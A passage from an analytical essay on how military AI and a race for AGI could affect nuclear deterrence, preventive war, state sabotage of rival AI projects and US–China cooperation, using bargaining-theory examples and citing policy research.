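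The defender also knows its own forces, so it can test its decoys against a simulated attack and keep the ones that work, while the attacker has to guess. Defenders can adapt to new sensors too. Lin gives the example of bombers. When radar made them visible, air forces flew low, jammed the radar and scattered strips of metal to confuse it. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) already recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception and for fielding large numbers of weapons.

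### Would superintelligence change the answer?

Fearon extends the argument to AGI and beyond. He calls mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack a revolution because a country with nuclear weapons can destroy another's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side won. He compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker state can win if it cares more.

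A superintelligent system would not end mutual deterrence unless it gave its owner a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon argues that it could not estimate the odds of a disarming strike with any confidence, because the strike would consist of thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together. It also could not predict a decision a general made by tossing a coin in private. If AI made submarines easy to find at sea, governments could move their missile submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy navies. A cyberattack on command networks would disable them only temporarily, and states could isolate those networks more thoroughly.

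Fearon admits that he has no answer to a system that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. He says that no policy will look adequate if one is free to imagine AGI having any ability.

Others expect AI to overcome these limits. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist with Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that superintelligence could open a window for a disarming strike. In the most detailed argument for this view, pimpale says that a country well ahead in AI could design new sensors, find ways around its rival's decoys and repeat the process faster than the rival could respond. By pimpale's estimate, the country would be able to strike two to five years after gaining such a lead.

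Much depends on whether the attacker can adapt faster than the defender in the physical world. AI might design a satellite in a day, but the attacker would still have to build and launch thousands of them in view of its rival. Tunnels and decoys are much simpler, and only a few of the defender's weapons need to survive. pimpale acknowledges that retaliation is usually easier to preserve than to prevent, but suggests that the attacker might disguise its weapons in orbit as data centres. A programme that large would be hard to hide, though, and the attacker would have to risk its cities by relying on equipment it had never tested at full scale.

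### How fear can do the damage

A state does not know what its rival's secret software can do, so it may fear a disarming strike that the rival could not carry out. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND report based on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. The report warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about missile positions could make a state feel much less secure.

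Suppose that in a crisis a leader rates peace as 0 on a scale of harm, being struck first as 100, and striking first as 60 because the enemy would retaliate. Striking first then makes sense only if she thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 60 percent. If her generals persuade her, rightly or wrongly, that AI has cut the harm from striking first to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Her rival can work this out, so he has more reason to expect an attack and to strike first himself.

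Fearon considers a premeditated attempt at a disarming strike unlikely, and worries more about mutual fear of a first strike in an intense crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly warns that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quicker to launch their own weapons.

Fear of a first strike also affects what states build outside a crisis. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and described larger nuclear forces as one way to offset a rival's better tracking. A larger arsenal can be stabilising if its owner is convinced that enough of it would survive an attack, but it also worsens the security dilemma.

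### Do confident states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz predicts that states confident of their second-strike capability will take fewer dangerous risks with AI. It would count against this prediction if those states automated heavily, or if states that feared losing theirs did not.

The United States fits this pattern. It has quiet submarines and a large arsenal, it promises to keep a human in the loop, and it chose not to build an uncrewed nuclear bomber. Horowitz suggests that confidence in these forces may be one reason senior officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks. But the American military also tests its systems strictly and finds AI hard to validate, which could make a country that felt less safe just as cautious.

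Russia is harder to explain. It has one of the two largest arsenals, including submarines and mobile missiles, and should feel secure. Yet it is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that Russia's weakness in conventional forces may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This is plausible, but it adds a second cause to the theory. He also suggests a third, that autocrats may like automation because it makes them less dependent on soldiers who might turn against them.

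China's history counts against the simple claim that a state will automate its nuclear decisions if its forces are vulnerable to a first strike. For decades China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, and it probably stored their warheads separately. Its ability to retaliate was weak, but it is not known to have automated its nuclear decisions. More recently it has built hundreds of silos. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) cited a Pentagon projection that China would have at least 1,500 warheads by 2035, though it had only about 620 in 2026. If China is expanding its arsenal partly because it fears a first strike, it has responded to that fear mainly with more weapons. It has also publicly agreed that humans should control nuclear use.

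Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting because they see themselves as vulnerable. Pakistan has little room to hide its launchers from India, and Indian missiles could arrive within minutes. No public evidence shows that Pakistan has given AI a role in nuclear decisions, and in 2013 it became the first country to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. That call is not what this theory would lead one to expect, though it may have little bearing on Pakistan's nuclear plans.

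North Korea fits the theory best, but the evidence is ambiguous. A law it adopted in 2022 requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" could mean that a machine launches the strike or that officers have standing orders to do so. The evidence outsiders can see is mostly hardware. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for shorter-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and reports preparations to produce substantially more. In 2021 the country fired missiles from a train, which Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher* interprets as an attempt to make its arsenal harder to destroy.

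Five countries are too few to settle the question, especially since the governments with the most reason to automate are also among the most secretive. So far, vulnerable states appear to have relied more on extra launchers and new hiding places than on AI. But if Horowitz is right about their incentives, the United States could make North Korea's use of AI more dangerous by getting better at finding North Korean missiles.

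## How uncertain and shifting AI power could lead to war

AI could lead to war even if it never makes a disarming strike possible. Two governments might each believe that AI would bring them victory, or one might attack because it expects AI to make its rival much stronger later. Political scientists explained both problems long before language models existed, and their reasoning also applies to a race for AGI. It gives good reason to expect sabotage and dangerous threats over AI. A deliberate war between nuclear powers to stop an AI project looks much less likely, mainly because of the damage it would do to both sides.

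### Why wars need explaining

War destroys things that both sides value. If two states fight over a province and one gets two-thirds of it, both would have done better to agree on that split beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) treats this waste as the central puzzle about war. It argues that an explanation of war must show why the two sides could not find a deal they both preferred, not just that a state could gain from fighting.

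Suppose states A and B are in dispute over something worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A expects p − a from war and B expects 1 − p − b. Both then prefer any peaceful division that satisfies:

p − a < A's share < p + b

If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of what is in dispute, both sides would do better with any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 than by fighting. The width of this range is a + b, the combined damage to the two sides, so a deal that both prefer to war exists whenever war would do any damage.

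Fearon therefore considers several familiar explanations of war incomplete. For example, no world government stops states from fighting, but that does not explain why they choose war when it does them so much harm. He finds two explanations that hold even if leaders are rational. States may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to lie about it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which one of them would later have a reason to break the bargain.

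He also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but notes that states can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that these cases are really commitment problems. This matters for AGI, which people often describe as a prize that only one country can win. The winner could share the economic gains with its rival, but it is hard to convince the rival of this before the race is over.

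The theory sets aside leaders who misjudge their chances out of pride, or who profit from a war while others die in it, though Fearon did not deny that they exist. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is therefore like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory can help us judge whether AI makes war more likely, but it cannot predict whether a given crisis will end in war.

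### When both sides expect to win

Suppose A has secretly built AI systems that it thinks give it a 70 percent chance of winning a war. B does not know about them and puts A's chance at 40 percent. Each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the disputed stakes by fighting. A therefore wants at least 60 percent of the stakes, and B will give it at most 50 percent, so no division satisfies both.

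No deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined cost of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. If war cost each side 0.2 instead, A would settle for 0.5 and B would give up to 0.6, so they could agree despite their different estimates.

A nuclear war would be so destructive that both sides could be better off with a deal even if they disagreed hugely about how the war would end. Disagreement is more dangerous where states expect fighting to do little damage, as they might in cyberspace or between drones at sea. A clash that both sides expected to stay small could still escalate.

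A could tell B that its AI systems are powerful. But a weaker A would make the same claim to get a better deal, so B has little reason to believe it. A could prove the claim by showing B how the systems work, but B might then find a way to counter them.

Japan faced this problem before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army, and a historian quoted by Fearon suggests that Japan's secrecy may have been part of the reason. The British, Japan's new allies, had a more accurate view. Japan could have corrected the Russians only by revealing strengths that it hoped to use against them. Japan's leaders were not sure they would win, and the navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its odds at sea.

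### Why AI strength is hard to count or show

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but there is no equivalent way to observe AI progress. In her RAND volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that the important progress is in datasets, code and private computer clusters. A government can copy code, hide it, or show only the parts that suit it.

A country can at least estimate how much computing power a rival has, because few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are easy to spot. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the RAND volume, considers this a promising start. But the rival may rent computers abroad, and others cannot easily tell whether a cluster is serving office workers or the army. Better algorithms also let a country do more with the same chips.

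Testing a rival's model would not establish for certain how capable it is, even for a government that had stolen a copy. Pruet and colleagues explain that a model may fail a task when it answers quickly but succeed when given more computing power to reason. A tester who gave it too little would underestimate it. Rendall and colleagues add that existing measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong.

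A good AI model also does not guarantee a good army. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. Nobody can judge that from a model's test scores, and a general may not know how well his own forces have absorbed AI until they fight. Shanahan, the retired general, said in the same set of interviews that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

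Some military AI capabilities lose their value once a state demonstrates them. A nuclear test proves that a bomb works without making the rest of the arsenal less dangerous. But if an AI system has found a flaw in a rival's air-defence software, the state using it could prove this by switching off a radar, and the rival would then repair the flaw. That state therefore has a strong reason to keep the flaw secret, which leaves the rival overestimating its defences.

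Rendall and colleagues worry that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its networks, and that both might expect to do well. Fearon, in his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues, is more hopeful. If each side suspects that the other has broken into its systems, neither can rely on a complicated operation going to plan, so starting one is riskier. He calls this a possible "mild force for peace". Both effects are plausible. The most dangerous government would be one that overestimates its own AI and underestimates its rival's, and nations have often overestimated themselves before a war.

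### When one side expects to fall behind

A state that knows exactly how strong its rival is may still attack because it expects to be much weaker later. This is preventive war. Pre-emption means striking first because the enemy is about to attack. Fearon argues that a rival's growth does not explain preventive war by itself, because the rising state wants to avoid war while it is still weak and so should be willing to offer concessions now and in the future. But it cannot commit to keep making them once it is strong.

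Suppose A and B share something worth 1 every year for eleven years. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it until the end, and each side loses 0.1 a year because of the war. In year one, each has an even chance of winning. From year two, a breakthrough in AI will raise A's chance to 0.9.

If B fights in year one, it expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year, or 4.4 in total. If B keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 in year one, even if A concedes everything. From year two, B would expect only 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, so A can take everything and B will have no reason to resist. B therefore attacks in year one, because peace is worth at most 1 to it in total, less than the 4.4 it expects from fighting.

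If the breakthrough raises A's chance of winning only to 0.55, B would still expect 0.35 a year from fighting later, so A has to leave B at least that much. Peace can then be worth 1 + 10 × 0.35 = 4.5 to B.

| A's chance of winning from year two | What A must leave B each year | Most B can get from peace | What B expects from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
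| 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |

The war also leaves A worse off than a deal would. In the worst case for B, A could give B everything in year one and 0.34 in each later year. B would then do as well as it would by fighting, and A would get 6.6 instead of the 4.4 it expects from war. But B has no reason to believe that A will still give it 0.34 in year seven.

This argument assumes that A will later take everything it can, which is a harsh view of how states behave. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because it did not expect the Americans to use their full strength. If B trusts A to leave it at least 0.34 a year, for reasons of trade, law or reputation, it has no reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could help states make binding commitments, which would address the problem directly, but nobody has shown how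 AGI would do this.

Attacking can be B's better choice even if B is unsure the breakthrough will happen. Suppose that without the breakthrough, A's chance would stay at 0.5 and B would therefore keep at least 0.4 a year. B then does better by attacking if it thinks the breakthrough is more than 15 percent likely. A few confident predictions could easily persuade a leader that it is.

However, the example assumes that war causes only small losses. If each side lost 0.41 a year or more from war, B would get less than 1 by fighting and would keep the peace even if it expected to lose everything later. A nuclear war would cause far greater losses than that. As Fearon argues, A's new strength would also be worth much less if B could still destroy A's cities. Between nuclear powers, the logic therefore applies better to steps that look likely to cause smaller losses than war, including sabotage.

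The history of nuclear programmes supports this. President Kennedy's administration considered action against China's nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about it in 1963. President Johnson decided against an attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1981 Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor, but Iraq was at war with Iran and could do little to retaliate.

### What a race for AGI adds

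Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to AGI between the United States and China. A country that races may lose, provoke a war, or build a system that nobody can control.

The danger of war comes largely from how quickly power could shift. If AI takes over AI research, each generation of systems could help build a better one faster, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Within months, one country might then gain a lead that its rivals could not close, the sort of jump that makes B attack in the example. A race would also make control of Taiwan matter more, because Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

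Even so, Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war would follow. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligent system may dismiss the idea as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. The two leading countries also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. The researchers think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

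Some people think the danger of losing control of AI is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work and let the United States negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he seems to assume China would not attack first and an American government would use its lead for safety work. Bargaining theory supports their first point, since a lead that lets one side dictate terms can also frighten the other into acting early.

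It is not clear that China is racing the United States to build AGI. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of a matching Chinese effort, or of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could start one.

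Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, similarly argues in the RAND volume that China may be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case sabotaging those companies would hurt its own plans. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army. This is sound advice, but he recognises that AI companies attract investors by exaggerating, and that they have much more influence than the government over what people expect.

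### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the fear of falling behind to prevent anyone from gaining a large lead in AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI.

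According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals have a reason to stop any country from building a superintelligent system. If the country keeps control of the system, it can threaten them, and if it loses control, the system endangers everyone. Under the resulting policy, as the Center for AI Safety describes it, rivals threaten preventive sabotage against any aggressive bid for AI dominance. If every government expects this response, none should make such a bid.

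Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a series of steps that starts with espionage and secret tampering with an AI's training, followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. Missile strikes would be a last resort. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Sabotage could in theory replace war. If B in the eleven-year example could reliably stop the breakthrough without any loss to itself, it could get up to 5 from peace, which is more than it expects from fighting.

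A common objection is that governments would not know when to act. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. AI research is continuous and mostly private, with no obvious point at which ordinary progress becomes a bid for dominance. A government could attack a harmless commercial project or miss a dangerous military one. However, governments may be able to see more of their rivals' progress than this suggests. Brundage cites a RAND finding that the leading AI companies are years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state hackers, and spies who can steal a model can probably also learn how well it works.

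Sabotage also seems unlikely to achieve much. Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet destroyed. A company can keep copies of its models in many places, and American AI development is spread across several large firms. Mueller notes that Washington would have difficulty making that development vulnerable enough to reassure China, even if it wanted to. But a delay could be enough if it gave the two governments time to negotiate.

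The threat of sabotage also deters the leader more than the country behind it. Mueller points out that if the leader threatened to retaliate against the attacker's own AI projects, a country losing the race might welcome the exchange, because the leader would lose more. To deter the attack, the leader would have to threaten something worse, perhaps a military strike. If the attack came anyway, the leader would have to carry out that threat or lose credibility.

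Threats of retaliation work badly against secret attacks, because a government that expects to stay hidden has little to fear from them. If an attack requires few resources, it may be worth trying even with a poor chance of success. Accidents could also raise tensions. If a data centre broke down during a race for AGI, its owners would have good reason to suspect sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer the critics by arguing that the threat of sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses it, because no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If so, the useful question is how to make the threat stable, so that it deters dangerous projects and nobody has to carry it out.

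The commitment problem would probably tempt governments to sabotage rivals' AI projects, but that temptation would not necessarily produce stable deterrence. Washington and Moscow took many years and several frightening crises to learn to live with the threat of mutual destruction, even though the event they were trying to deter, a nuclear attack, would have been unmistakable. Governments have not agreed on what would trigger sabotage of an AI project or how far it could go.

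Mueller prefers to combine deterrence with other ways of discouraging an attack. A state can protect its AI projects, threaten to punish an attacker, or reassure its rival that peace will be bearable. These methods can conflict, because a state cannot both protect a data centre well and reassure its rival by leaving it easy to destroy. He particularly favours defensive measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify an attacker. Reassurance matters because leaders compare war with the peace they expect. His example is Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race for AGI would feel similarly desperate.

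### Whether faster progress would be safer

Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND volume that the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone is to building it. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises. If AGI came quickly and governments could follow its progress, they would know better what their rivals could do. AGI might then help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

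Her argument assumes that governments can observe things like test results and the computing power behind a model, but she accepts that a country hoping for a temporary advantage may prefer secrecy. She also does not expect full AGI for 15 to 30 years, so even her faster path might leave a long period of uncertainty.

More openness would help with the information problem but could worsen the commitment problem. In the eleven-year example, B keeps the peace as long as it thinks A's breakthrough is less than 15 percent likely. If A proved that the breakthrough was coming, B would attack. Openness therefore carries the least risk when it shows that the rivals are close in power, and the most when it shows that one is about to gain a large lead.

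The speed of the shift also matters. If A's chance of winning rose by 0.05 each year instead of jumping from 0.5 to 0.9, it would still reach 0.9 by year nine, but B would never do better by fighting. B's loss each year would be small enough for A to offset with concessions that year. This is a strong reason to prefer slow progress, provided it does not end in a sudden jump.

Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2023 companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were reporting only days or weeks of outside testing. Brundage fears that a government could believe, on incomplete evidence, that a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons, and that it would have weeks to decide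 how to respond.

He wants countries to agree on safety standards, check that everyone complies and punish those who don't, with military force if necessary. He thinks such force would differ from an ordinary preventive attack because the target would have broken known rules. A country that had never accepted the rules would probably not see it that way.

Brundage's urgency rests partly on a forecast that, by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he thinks it will then take more than a few years to spread through armies and economies. If Mueller is right, governments have more time to adjust. But his argument also implies that a false belief in Brundage's timetable could be just as dangerous as that timetable proving correct.

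### How long a lead would last

Horowitz and Kahn, who ran the experiments on automation bias, doubt that AGI will arrive at a single decisive moment and expect progress to be gradual and uneven. They think countries will gain more from putting AI to use than from reaching some threshold first. If they are right, the sudden jump in AI power that makes preventive war attractive may never come.

Past technological leads have been fairly short. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949, and Soviet spies helped end it. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published one with comparable results on several tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

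Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the RAND volume, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones so close together that none will have time to reshape the world before the others catch up. They add that a government unsure how long its lead will last has less reason to do anything drastic with it. Rendall and colleagues also note the argument that espionage could make any advantage brief.

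These gaps between models may understate the gap in power. Brundage thinks that a lack of computing power will be the main constraint on countries close behind the United States. Two countries with equally good models would not be equally powerful if one could run ten times as many copies. And if AI began to speed up its own development, a seven-month lead could matter much more than it does now.

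A short lead can also tempt the country that holds it to attack. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.9 in year two but falls back to 0.5 from year three. If A attacks in year two, it expects 0.8 a year for ten years, or 8 in total. If it stays at peace, it can get at most 1 that year and 0.6 in each of the next nine, or 6.4. A now has a reason to fight before its position gets worse. Mueller warns that a state with AGI might attack others to preserve its advantage.

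The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use that lead to threaten Moscow with war, although some prominent people urged it to. It had only a handful of bombs in the first two years and had just finished fighting a world war. A country that led in AI would also need time to turn its models into working weapons and trained units. If that took longer than its rival needed to catch up, the lead would end before the military could use it.

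## How AI rivalry affects cooperation on global problems

Rivalry over AI has made it harder for governments to agree on how to govern the technology, and distrust between the United States and China has slowed their joint research. There is much less evidence that AI has damaged cooperation on climate change or pandemics, which disputes over money, trade and sovereignty were already harming. AI also helps directly with some shared problems. AI accidents are one of the few subjects that the United States and China have recently agreed to discuss more.

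### When a rival gains more

Every country is safer if someone detects a new virus early. A government may still refuse to join a shared system for detecting one if it thinks a rival will benefit more. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that it is an obstacle to cooperation separate from the fear that a partner will cheat. Because no world government protects it, a state has to consider that a partner might use a larger gain today to threaten it later.

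Suppose a joint disease-surveillance system would give state A a benefit of 10, because A has more computers to analyse the data, and state B a benefit of 6. Following Grieco, B subtracts the gap between the two, multiplied by a number w that measures how much B minds falling behind:

Value to B = 6 − w × (10 − 6) = 6 − 4w

If w is 0, B cares only about its own benefit and joins. If w is 1, the system is still worth 2 to B. If w exceeds 1.5, the value is negative and B refuses, even though the system would protect both countries.

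AI could make refusal more likely by widening the gap. If better models let A get 14 from the same data, B refuses once w exceeds 0.75. AI could also raise w, for instance if B's leaders believe medical data will help A train models with military uses.

A can often save the deal by sharing its gain. If w is 2, the system is worth −2 to B, but A needs to transfer only a little more than 0.4, perhaps as computing time, for B to join. This is enough because the transfer both raises B's benefit and lowers A's. Grieco expected states to seek such compensation.

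Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that the problem shrinks when many states take part. Suppose eight more countries join, each with a benefit of 6, and B compares itself with the average of the other nine, which is about 6.4. The gap is then so small that B would prefer no system only if w exceeded 13.5. If the others can go ahead without B, it should join however much it minds the gap, because staying out would leave it further behind.

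This reply no longer works if B compares its gains only with A's and ignores the other eight. Snidal accepted that relative gains matter most between two states. AI is unusually close to that case because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Disease surveillance is not close to it, because a virus can emerge anywhere and a system covering only two countries would miss most outbreaks.

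Officials talk about AI in terms of relative gains. In February 2026 the American representative at the United Nations warned it not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine strategic competition this century, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. In September Trump told the UN that his country was well ahead of China in AI and intended to stay ahead. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that certain major powers opposed global rules to preserve their superiority. Trump's and Fu's statements both appear in CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

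Nobody has shown that a government turned down cooperation on disease or climate because of a rival's AI. The two largest recent setbacks to cooperation in these fields were the United States' withdrawals from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. Trump first announced the WHO withdrawal in 2020 and the Paris withdrawal in 2017, before ChatGPT existed, and he complained of the WHO's handling of Covid-19 and the agreement's cost to American industry. His April 2025 order in support of coal did cite the electricity needs of AI data centres, but he had already promised to revive coal during his 2016 campaign.

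### Security controls and joint research

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024, though it later allowed some sales of powerful chips. On 16 November 2026 it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company involved is headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

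The chip rules let American and Chinese scientists write papers together but can still hinder their research. A Chinese laboratory that lacks the chips cannot run the same experiments as its American partner, and scientists use similar chips to model proteins and the weather. No one knows how much research this has prevented.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled from 2010 to 2021. In 2021 it grew by only 2.1 percent, the slowest rate since 2010. The paper also finds that international papers made up a shrinking share of machine-learning research from 2020 to 2024, and links this to a decline in collaboration between the two countries.

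The slowdown began before the first chip rules, which makes them a less likely cause. The pandemic had already closed borders, and the American government had been investigating scientists' links with China since 2018. The international share of papers can also fall without anyone ending a collaboration, if Chinese researchers publish many more papers among themselves.

The evidence about the investigations is better. Ruixue Jia and colleagues compared two groups of American scientists, those who had worked with colleagues in China and those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the National Institutes of Health, the main federal agency for medical research, began investigating foreign ties in 2018, the first group became less productive than the second. The difference was greater when the researchers took citations into account. In a separate survey of about 1,300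 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

These studies show that security policy can damage science, including the medical research that matters in a pandemic, but they do not show that AI was the cause, since the investigators were mainly looking for undisclosed foreign funding and theft of research. Restrictions on computers also predate the AI race. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying chips for China's Tianhe-2 supercomputer because it suspected a link to nuclear weapons research. China has also limited foreign access to research. In 2023 its largest academic database cut off foreign subscribers from part of its contents.

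The science and technology agreement between the United States and China, first signed in 1979, is the clearest sign that AI itself now limits scientific cooperation. When the two countries renewed it in December 2024, they confined it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies, including AI. This is a loss for the science. Bedoor AlShebli and colleagues found in 2024 that AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese authors had more impact than papers from either country alone, although that may be partly because strong researchers seek each other out.

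Governments have real reasons for some of these controls, since the same model can help design a vaccine or a weapon. A narrow restriction on dangerous work could protect the rest of a collaboration if it reassured security officials about safer joint projects, such as flood research.

### Who has the computers

According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for about 190 other countries. A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found the same national shares and estimated that companies owned about 80 percent of the total. Its data covered perhaps a fifth or less of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The national shares are also based on where the machines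 are located and don't measure who can rent them.

Renting AI is enough for many purposes, but countries that only rent have little influence over what they get. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that most countries, including some rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) summarises the panel's warning that developing countries often depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or adapt to their own societies. Errors in machine translation of some languages can affect a diagnosis or a choice of treatment.

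Countries that depend on American AI can also lose access to it. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), experts describe partners of the United States who wanted reassurance after Washington held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The November chip rule could add to this dependence because it exempts companies based in the United States, which may make it easier for Malaysia or Brazil to host an American-owned data centre than to build its own.

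Poorer states want to build their own AI capacity as well as have permission to use the technology. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegates at a UN meeting in July 2026 called for investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

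This difference in priorities could hold up cooperation on AI safety. A government that has no advanced AI may see little reason to accept rules about it, or to report accidents, unless it gets something in return. There is no clear case of this yet, but public health has a good precedent. Around the beginning of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine. Indonesians were dying of the disease and did not expect to be able to afford the vaccine. WHO members did not agree until 2011 that companies using flu samples should give something back. When they adopted a broader pandemic agreement in May 2025, they left the same question about other viruses to later negotiations.

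AI could revive this quarrel, because companies can now get value from a virus's genetic sequence without handling a sample. Still, the quarrel is about who profits from shared material, which rich and poor countries have argued over for decades. Since the 1990s, climate talks have had a similar dispute over who should pay.

The United States and China are also competing for partners. By the end of June 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to create China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Several experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues feared that the two groups would split the debate into rival camps. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that other countries pool their computers and expertise, as Brazil is doing in 100 research projects with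 Latin American and African partners.

The competition has some benefits for countries outside both camps. Chinese companies have released many models that anyone can download and run, and the experts thought these had done more than Chinese diplomacy to build other countries' capacity. A foreign government cannot withdraw a model that runs on a country's own computers, although the country still needs the computers and people who can maintain them.

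### Whether people accept the same facts

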